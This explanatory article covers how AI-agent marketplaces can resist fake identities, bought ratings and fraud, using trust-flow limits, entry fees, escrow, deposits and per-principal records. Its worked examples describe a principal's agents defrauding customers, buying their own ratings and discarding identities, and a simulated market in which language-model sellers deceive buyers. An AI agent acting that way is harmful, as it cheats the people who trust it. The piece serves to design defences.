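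1. The law firm's agent asks a pathfinder, a search service outside the blockchain, for one or more chains of links that can together carry $5 from it to the seller.
2. The program checks the route, passes the $5 to the seller and reserves the same amount of capacity on the links used. Until the purchase is resolved, no other payment can use that capacity.
3. The law firm's agent reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity and adds $5 to a direct link from the law firm to the seller. A neutral report only frees it. A bad report permanently destroys the reserved capacity.
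4. If no report arrives before a deadline, anyone can have the program treat the purchase as neutral.

A bad report reduces what the seller, and anyone else behind the same links, can take later. It does not return the law firm's money, because the seller has already received it.

The reservation stops P from using the same trust many times through different identities. Suppose honest agents extend $8 of trust to P's agents in total. Under plain maximum flow, each of P's thousand identities could justify an $8 payment, for a total of $8,000. In AgentValve they all draw on the same $8, so the money that honest agents have at risk with P at any moment cannot exceed the capacity of the links from honest agents to P's. The program does not need to know which agents are P's, and if P and Q collude, the limit applies to both together.

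Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two policies that let spending grow with the number or the value of good reports. With 10,000 false identities, both policies authorised 10,000 times as much spending as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. These results follow directly from the rules, so they are better evidence that the prototype applies the rules correctly than of how a real market would behave.

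The limit applies only at a single moment, so losses can add up over time. P can complete ten $5 translations properly, receive ten good reports and earn a direct link of $50 from the law firm. It can then take a $50 order and deliver nothing. It can also sell work whose faults appear only after the deadline. Since the program treats silence as neutral, P regains the capacity and can use it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services, though longer deadlines also tie up capacity for longer.

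P can also attack as a buyer, by filing bad reports to destroy trust between honest agents. It first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest seller and reporting favourably. Each chain has a maximum length, which limits the damage. If the maximum is ten links, P can pay an honest seller $5, then send $5 through a chain of honest agents to another agent it controls and complain, destroying up to $40 of capacity between the honest agents. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, the damage averaged at most 3.6 times the payment, because links with less capacity further along the chain limited it. The calculation counts gross payments, so if the honest seller refunds P, the attack costs less and the link remains. P can also block capacity without destroying it, by withholding its report until the deadline.

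AgentValve may refuse many payments from honest buyers. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links with a median capacity of about $12. The researchers tried 100 payments of up to that amount between agents connected by some chain. In 44 cases, the links could not have carried the payment by any route. AgentValve admitted 41 of the payments when it could use up to four chains of at most six links, and 50 when it could use up to eight chains of at most ten links. In an artificial market with 8,192 agents and six links each, the looser setting admitted every payment. A mature market might look more like that one, but only if honest agents extend much more trust to one another than they do now.

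Checking a payment over a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents at the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used, and longer routes cost more. The median x402 payment is one cent, so AgentValve suits a $500 contract better than a single web request.

Newcomers enter through trust roots, agents that the system assumes are honest and that extend the first links. Somebody has to choose these roots, which is the kind of central decision that open marketplaces try to avoid. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a root if the root's link to the seller is large enough. A new seller gets a link from a root by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, such as $20 for a $20 link. If P uses up that link in one fraud and the victim reports it, P has gained nothing. However, an honest translation agent must also pay the $20 before it has earned anything.

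## Raising the cost of new identities and bought ratings

AgentValve charges an entry fee, so P must pay each time it cheats, abandons an agent and returns under a new name. Without such a fee, P can register a new translation agent for the price of a transaction as soon as the old one's score collapses. Same-principal exclusion doesn't prevent this, because the new agent has no ratings to exclude, and its empty record makes it more useful to P than the old agent.

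### Why free names make newcomers suspect

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation a community can sustain when anybody can change names for free. In their model, participants meet in random pairs each period, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everybody can look up the history of every name. After each period, a share α of the participants leave for good, and newcomers replace them.

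If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everybody honest: participants cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly last time, and cheat anyone who did not. But a cheat who can get a new name for free avoids the punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one malicious participant or one wrong keystroke would end all cooperation, and in a large community somebody makes such a mistake in almost every period.

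What still works is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established participants, or veterans, cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it. The necessary amount follows from what a cheat would gain. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that veterans cheat newcomers with probability q. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 point. With a probability of 0.9 it is still there in the next period, now as a newcomer. It then meets a veteran nine times in ten and loses 2 points if the veteran cheats it. In the remaining meetings it misses the chance to gain 1 point by cheating a newcomer itself. The new name therefore costs it

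0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q

This has to be at least 1 point, so veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. Over an average stay of ten periods, a participant earns 9.47 points instead of 10, a loss of about 5 per cent. The loss rises to 11 per cent if a fifth of the participants leave in each period.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers transfer something to veterans. An old name in good standing has to be worth enough more than a new one to deter cheating, and a transfer creates that difference with the least waste. Restricting newcomers to small deals also creates a difference, but nobody receives what the newcomers lose. By this reasoning, a new translation agent should work at a discount rather than be limited to small orders.

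The proof assumes that buyers and sellers meet at random, but in an agent marketplace they choose each other. If P's new agent gives its discounts to P's own buyers, its dues go back to P. A marketplace that requires a newcomer to complete ten cheap jobs must therefore count only jobs for independent customers, so it again needs either a principal map or payments that leave P.

Later researchers looked for gentler treatment of newcomers. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) cites work by Feldman and colleagues, who found that a community should punish newcomers only when turnover is high. It also cites a suggestion to treat newcomers according to how newcomers are currently behaving. Friedman and Resnick had considered raising and lowering the dues with the number of recent offences, but found that this helps little in a large community, where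 there are always some offences. In an agent marketplace, P could also abuse such a rule by registering a thousand agents that cheat, so that buyers turn against every newcomer, including the new agents of P's competitors.

An entry fee charges the dues in money. No one has to judge who has misbehaved, but the same fee is a smaller burden on the rich than on the poor. Friedman and Resnick describe a community where wealthy participants care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. In the model above, a fee must exceed 111 units to deter a wealthy cheat, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is about 1 point. A poor participant's entire stay is worth only 10 units, so that fee would keep out everyone who is poor. A fee low enough to admit them would not deter wealthy cheats.

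### When a reputation is worth more to betray than to keep

Friedman and Resnick's participants play for the same stakes at every meeting. In a marketplace, a good reputation brings more and larger orders, so the amount an agent can steal grows with it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital with two parts, each between 0 and 1. F is the score, and M, the maturity of the record, measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Together they determine v, the amount of customers' money that passes through the agent in each period. In the researchers' simulations

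v = √(F × M)

An agent with a perfect score but a maturity of 0.04 therefore attracts a fifth of the business it would attract with the same score and a mature record.

In each period, the agent either works honestly and keeps a share f of v, or betrays its customers and takes a larger share θ. After a betrayal it starts again with almost no reputation and pays a fixed cost for doing so. Income in the next period counts β times as much as income now, where β is below 1 and lies closer to 1 the more often customers arrive. If each job changes the reputation only slightly, honest work for ever is worth fv / (1 − β). The temptation to betray therefore grows with reputation if

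θ > f / (1 − β)

Suppose P runs a purchasing agent that spends customers' money for them. It keeps 6 per cent and could run off with 70 per cent, which are the researchers' baseline values. If the most successful agent handles $10,000 per period, their other baseline values correspond to a cost of $500 for starting again and to $100 of business per period for a new identity. With β = 0.9, the formula gives these totals:

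| Customers' money per period | Value of staying honest | Value of one betrayal and a new start |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 |
| $4,460 | $2,676 | $2,676 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

P's agent stays honest while it is small and betrays its customers once it handles more than $4,460. Beyond that point, a buyer is wrong to trust it more because of its long record. With β = 0.95, honest work is worth $12,000 to the largest agent and betrayal is worth $6,614, so the same reputation keeps it honest. These totals leave out the cost of doing good work, which would make honesty less attractive.

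The cost of starting again matters just as much. If it were $50 instead of $500, betrayal would be profitable at every size, because P could rob the first customers of each new identity and move on. This cost includes rebuilding a reputation, so rating manipulation can lower it, though Gatta and colleagues leave manipulation out of their model. Where a false rating costs less than a cent, P can rebuild a reputation cheaply.

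In the model, P also pays the $500 whether or not it returns. In reality, P can take the money and leave the market for good. With $2,000 of business, P would then gain $1,400 by betrayal and $1,200 by honest work. An expensive new identity therefore deters only principals who want to come back.

P may not need a new identity after a fraud. If 200 customers have rated its agent 95 on average and the victim rates it 0, a plain mean falls only to 94.5. Gatta and colleagues found that betrayal was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when an agent had to start again than when it kept its identity and part of its reputation. A marketplace should therefore mark a proven fraud so prominently that the old identity becomes worthless, instead of averaging it with earlier ratings.

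A forfeitable deposit works against both kinds of betrayal because P has already handed the money over. Suppose the marketplace requires a deposit of 15 per cent of the money an agent handles, and each dollar locked up costs the agent 3 cents per period in lost income. For the largest agent, betraying and starting again is then worth about $5,050, betraying and leaving about $5,500, and working honestly $5,550, so P stays honest by a margin of about $50.

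This protection reduces honest sellers' income. The largest agent's income falls from $600 to $555 per period. Gatta and colleagues also proved that a higher deposit never increases honest sellers' effort and can reduce it, because additional business earns them less. They recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents betrayal. If locking up money is very expensive for sellers, raising the deposit can even make betrayal more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because an honest agent bears the cost of locking up the deposit every period, while a traitor loses the deposit once. Paying interest on deposits reduces this problem.

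The model uses no data from real marketplaces, and its results depend on values that nobody has measured, such as the share of customers' money that an agent can steal. It is more useful for showing which quantities a marketplace needs to know than for setting a deposit.

### A simulated market with replaceable sellers

Karten and colleagues tested identity replacement with language models in another part of *Agent Bazaar*. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. One principal controlled K of the sellers and used them to sell poor cars as better ones, with a different writing style for each identity. In each step, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could buy one car. Buyers then voted on whether the description had been accurate. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten.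 When the reputation of one of the principal's identities fell below 0.3, the principal replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8.

The researchers set K to 0, 3, 6 or 9 and ran each setting three times. All sellers used Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. With three identities, the principal took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue from any of the three groups of buyers. With nine, it took 10 to 17 per cent.

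That is far less than the three quarters of sellers it controlled, so the buyers avoided most of the bad offers. But honest trade suffered too. The number of bids fell from about ten per step when there were three false sellers to six when there were nine, as buyers increasingly passed on suspicious listings. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while the principal's identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers without special instructions did not use this difference consistently.

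With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, a sceptical prompt cut the principal's share of revenue by about 30 per cent without much reducing trade. The prompt gave buyers the usual price range for each grade of car, warned them that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. Buyers had been losing heavily on their purchases and now almost broke even. In a real market, somebody would first have to know the correct price ranges.

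Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for detecting false sellers, buying at good prices and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 per cent, while the number of false sellers it faced during training grew from three to about seven. It still bought from false sellers 11 per cent of the time. The gain is small because the untrained model was already good at the task. The researchers did not test the trained model against sellers that adapt to it.

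The starting score of 0.8 favours the principal because a new identity has a much higher score than the one it replaces. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) found that giving newcomers the highest score makes a community most productive but prevents identity replacement only in limited cases. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes starting newcomers at the highest score at which replacing an identity still costs more than it gains. Replacement is free in *Agent Bazaar*, and the principal abandons an identity at a score of 0.3, so this rule would start newcomers no higher than 0.3 and make honest new sellers look like frauds.

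Karten and colleagues used a starting score of 0.8 in every run, so their results do not show how much this generous start contributed to the principal's revenue. They also did not compare the principal with one that had to keep its K identities, so the results combine the effect of having many identities with the effect of replacing them. The results do not cover self-praise either, because only buyers voted and the principal controlled none of them. With a few fake buyers, the principal could have kept its identities above 0.3 for longer.

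### How high a commission has to be

Charging for each sale raises the price of self-praise. In 2005, Bhattacharjee and Goel derived the conditions under which a transaction fee prevents false feedback. The principle is simple. If the marketplace takes a commission c on a price p and the network charges a fee f, a self-purchase costs P cp + f. It pays as long as

cp + f < gain from the better score

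The gain shrinks with every rating, because each additional top rating raises the average by less. Suppose P's translation agent has twenty ratings with an average of 80, a translation costs $5, the network fee is 2 cents, and each additional point on the score is worth $2 in later profits. P continues to buy from itself until the next rating would cost more than it brings in:

| Commission | Cost of each self-purchase | Self-purchases | Final score |
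|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.02 | 180 | 98.0 |
| 10% | $0.52 | 19 | 89.7 |
| 25% | $1.27 | 5 | 84.0 |
| 40% | $2.02 | 0 | 80.0 |

A moderate commission thus limits the inflation without ending it, and is least effective for new agents. If an agent has only three ratings averaging 80, the first false rating raises its score by five points, worth $10, or twice the price of the translation. Only a commission larger than the price itself could deter that purchase. A cut-off has a similar effect. If the law firm considers only agents with at least 90, P will pay another 52 cents to get from 89.7 to 90, even if the points below 90 were worth much less.

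The marketplace also collects the commission on every honest sale. Traupman (2007) doubted that a fee high enough to prevent false feedback would be low enough to keep legitimate users. P can pay almost no commission by collecting its ratings on a one-cent service, where 10 per cent is a tenth of a cent. A marketplace can respond by giving less weight to ratings of cheap purchases or by charging a fixed fee per sale, but a fixed fee would make small services unaffordable.

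Charging the rater instead of the seller would be worse, because it would remove honest ratings before false ones. An honest customer gets nothing for rating a translation, so even a charge of a few cents may deter the customer. P earns $1.90 from the first false rating in the example, so P would still pay the charge.

### Receipts and outside evaluators

Xiong and colleagues list four conditions for a trustworthy score: the ratings must be comparable, no single rating may move the score much, each rating must relate to a verifiable interaction, and manipulation must be expensive. Requiring proof of payment for each rating meets the third condition but does little for the fourth, because when P pays its own seller, it gets the money back and loses only the network fee.

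The receipt is expensive only if an outsider keeps some of the money. ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026, offers one way to do this. The buyer pays into escrow, the seller submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the seller or refund the buyer. If the evaluator charges $1, each of P's self-purchases costs at least $1.02. In the example with twenty ratings, P would stop after eight, with a score of 85.7. The evaluator has to be independent, because otherwise P could choose one of its own agents and collect the fee itself.

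Escrow also reduces the profit from betrayal, because the seller cannot keep the payment for work that the evaluator rejects. If P's purchasing agent could take only 50 per cent of its customers' money instead of 70, betrayal with a new start would be worth $4,554 to the largest agent, less than the $6,000 from honest work.

For a $5 translation, a $1 charge is high but perhaps bearable. But the typical x402 payment is one cent. Ramji and colleagues note that escrow services have minimum amounts such as $1, a hundred times the payment they would protect. The marketplace could have an evaluator check one purchase in a thousand, chosen at random, which would cost a tenth of a cent per purchase on average. That would help find bad work, but it would raise the cost of each of P's self-purchases by only the same amount.

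### Deposits and how P divides them

Raters can pay a deposit too, and forfeit it if the marketplace shows that a rating was false. The risk of losing the deposit is what deters P, because locking up the money costs little. At 5 per cent interest, locking up $100 for a month costs about 41 cents, after which P can use the same $100 for another false customer. If the marketplace catches one false rating in twenty, a $100 deposit adds $5 to the expected cost of each false rating.

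Unlike an entry fee, a deposit needs somebody to decide who has broken the rules. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees for this reason, because people on the internet often distrust any central authority. The marketplace also has to choose who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the first customer who complains, P can file a complaint from one of its own wallets and recover the money before any real victim complains.

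Some marketplaces might give raters with larger deposits more influence. How much P gains from dividing its money among several identities then depends on the formula. Suppose P deposits S in total and divides it equally among k identities. If an identity with deposit s has influence g(s), P's total influence is k × g(S / k). For three simple formulas this gives:

- Proportional, g(s) = s: the total is k × S / k = S, so dividing the deposit changes nothing.
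- Square root, g(s) = √s: the total is k × √(S / k) = √k × √S, so k identities have √k times the influence of one.
- Square, g(s) = s²: the total is k × (S / k)² = S² / k, so P does best with a single identity.

With a deposit of $100, P's influence is as follows:

| Identities | Proportional | Square root | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

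Weighting influence by the square root of a deposit restrains the rich only if they can't split their deposits across identities. If P deposits $10,000 under one name and the law firm deposits $100, P has ten times the law firm's influence, instead of the hundred times it would have under a proportional formula. But if the minimum deposit is $1, P can split the $10,000 across 10,000 identities and have a thousand times the law firm's influence, which is ten times what the proportional formula would give it.

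Making influence proportional to the square of the deposit removes the reason to create extra identities, but it gives a depositor with ten times the money a hundred times the influence. It also encourages P and Q to pool their deposits. If their deposits are equal, together they have four times the influence each had alone, and they appear as a single large depositor.

Only the proportional formula gives P the same influence with one identity as with many, but P can still openly buy influence over its own agents' scores. If four honest customers deposit $10 each and rate P's transcription agent 60, P can deposit $40, rate it 100 and raise the score to 80, whether it uses one wallet or forty. P gets the $40 back unless somebody proves that the rating was false.

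With a principal map, the marketplace can use the square root again. It adds up all of a principal's deposits before taking the root, so P gains nothing by dividing them. Each missed link restores part of the advantage. If P splits the same total equally between two groups of wallets that look independent, P has √2, or about 1.4, times the influence of a single group.

### One record per principal

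Fees and deposits make a fresh start expensive. A marketplace that verifies principals can prevent one entirely by attaching the record of misconduct to the principal, so that each of P's new agents begins with P's history. Friedman and Resnick proposed this in 2001 with a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. Like a marketplace tag, it is limited to one per person and does not reveal who the person is. The person chooses the identifier and hides it mathematically before sending it to an intermediary, which signs it without being able to read it, like someone signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. It can guess from the timing if the person uses the identifier immediately, so waiting for a random period is safer.

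Using a once-in-a-lifetime identifier is optional, but others have reason to distrust anyone who doesn't use one. Those who do can trust one another from the first meeting, because a newcomer among them cannot be a cheat returning under a new name. In Friedman and Resnick's model, this removes the need for dues and works equally well for rich and poor.

The change helps some honest newcomers and hurts others. A small translation company with a credential no longer has to pay a fee or work at a loss to show that it is not P under a new name. It still has to show that it translates well, since a clean record is not evidence of skill. Newcomers who cannot get a credential, or don't want one, are worse off than before, because buyers will now suspect them in particular.

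A permanent record also makes early mistakes more damaging. If a company's first agent loses a customer's money through a software error, the error counts against all the company's later agents. One remedy is to let old offences expire. In Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, one period of punishment is enough to keep participants honest. Another remedy is to score the quality of each agent's work separately and share only records of proven misconduct among them. A company's weak transcription agent then doesn't lower its translation agent's score, but proven fraud by either one counts against both.

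P can still get another record through a nominee or a new company, so starting over costs as much as that credential. Even a perfect record cannot deter a principal who plans to leave. P's largest purchasing agent could take $7,000 from its customers once, compared with $6,000 from staying honest, and P would not care about a bad record afterwards. To protect against that last fraud, the marketplace needs to hold money in advance or keep the order small enough that P has little to take.
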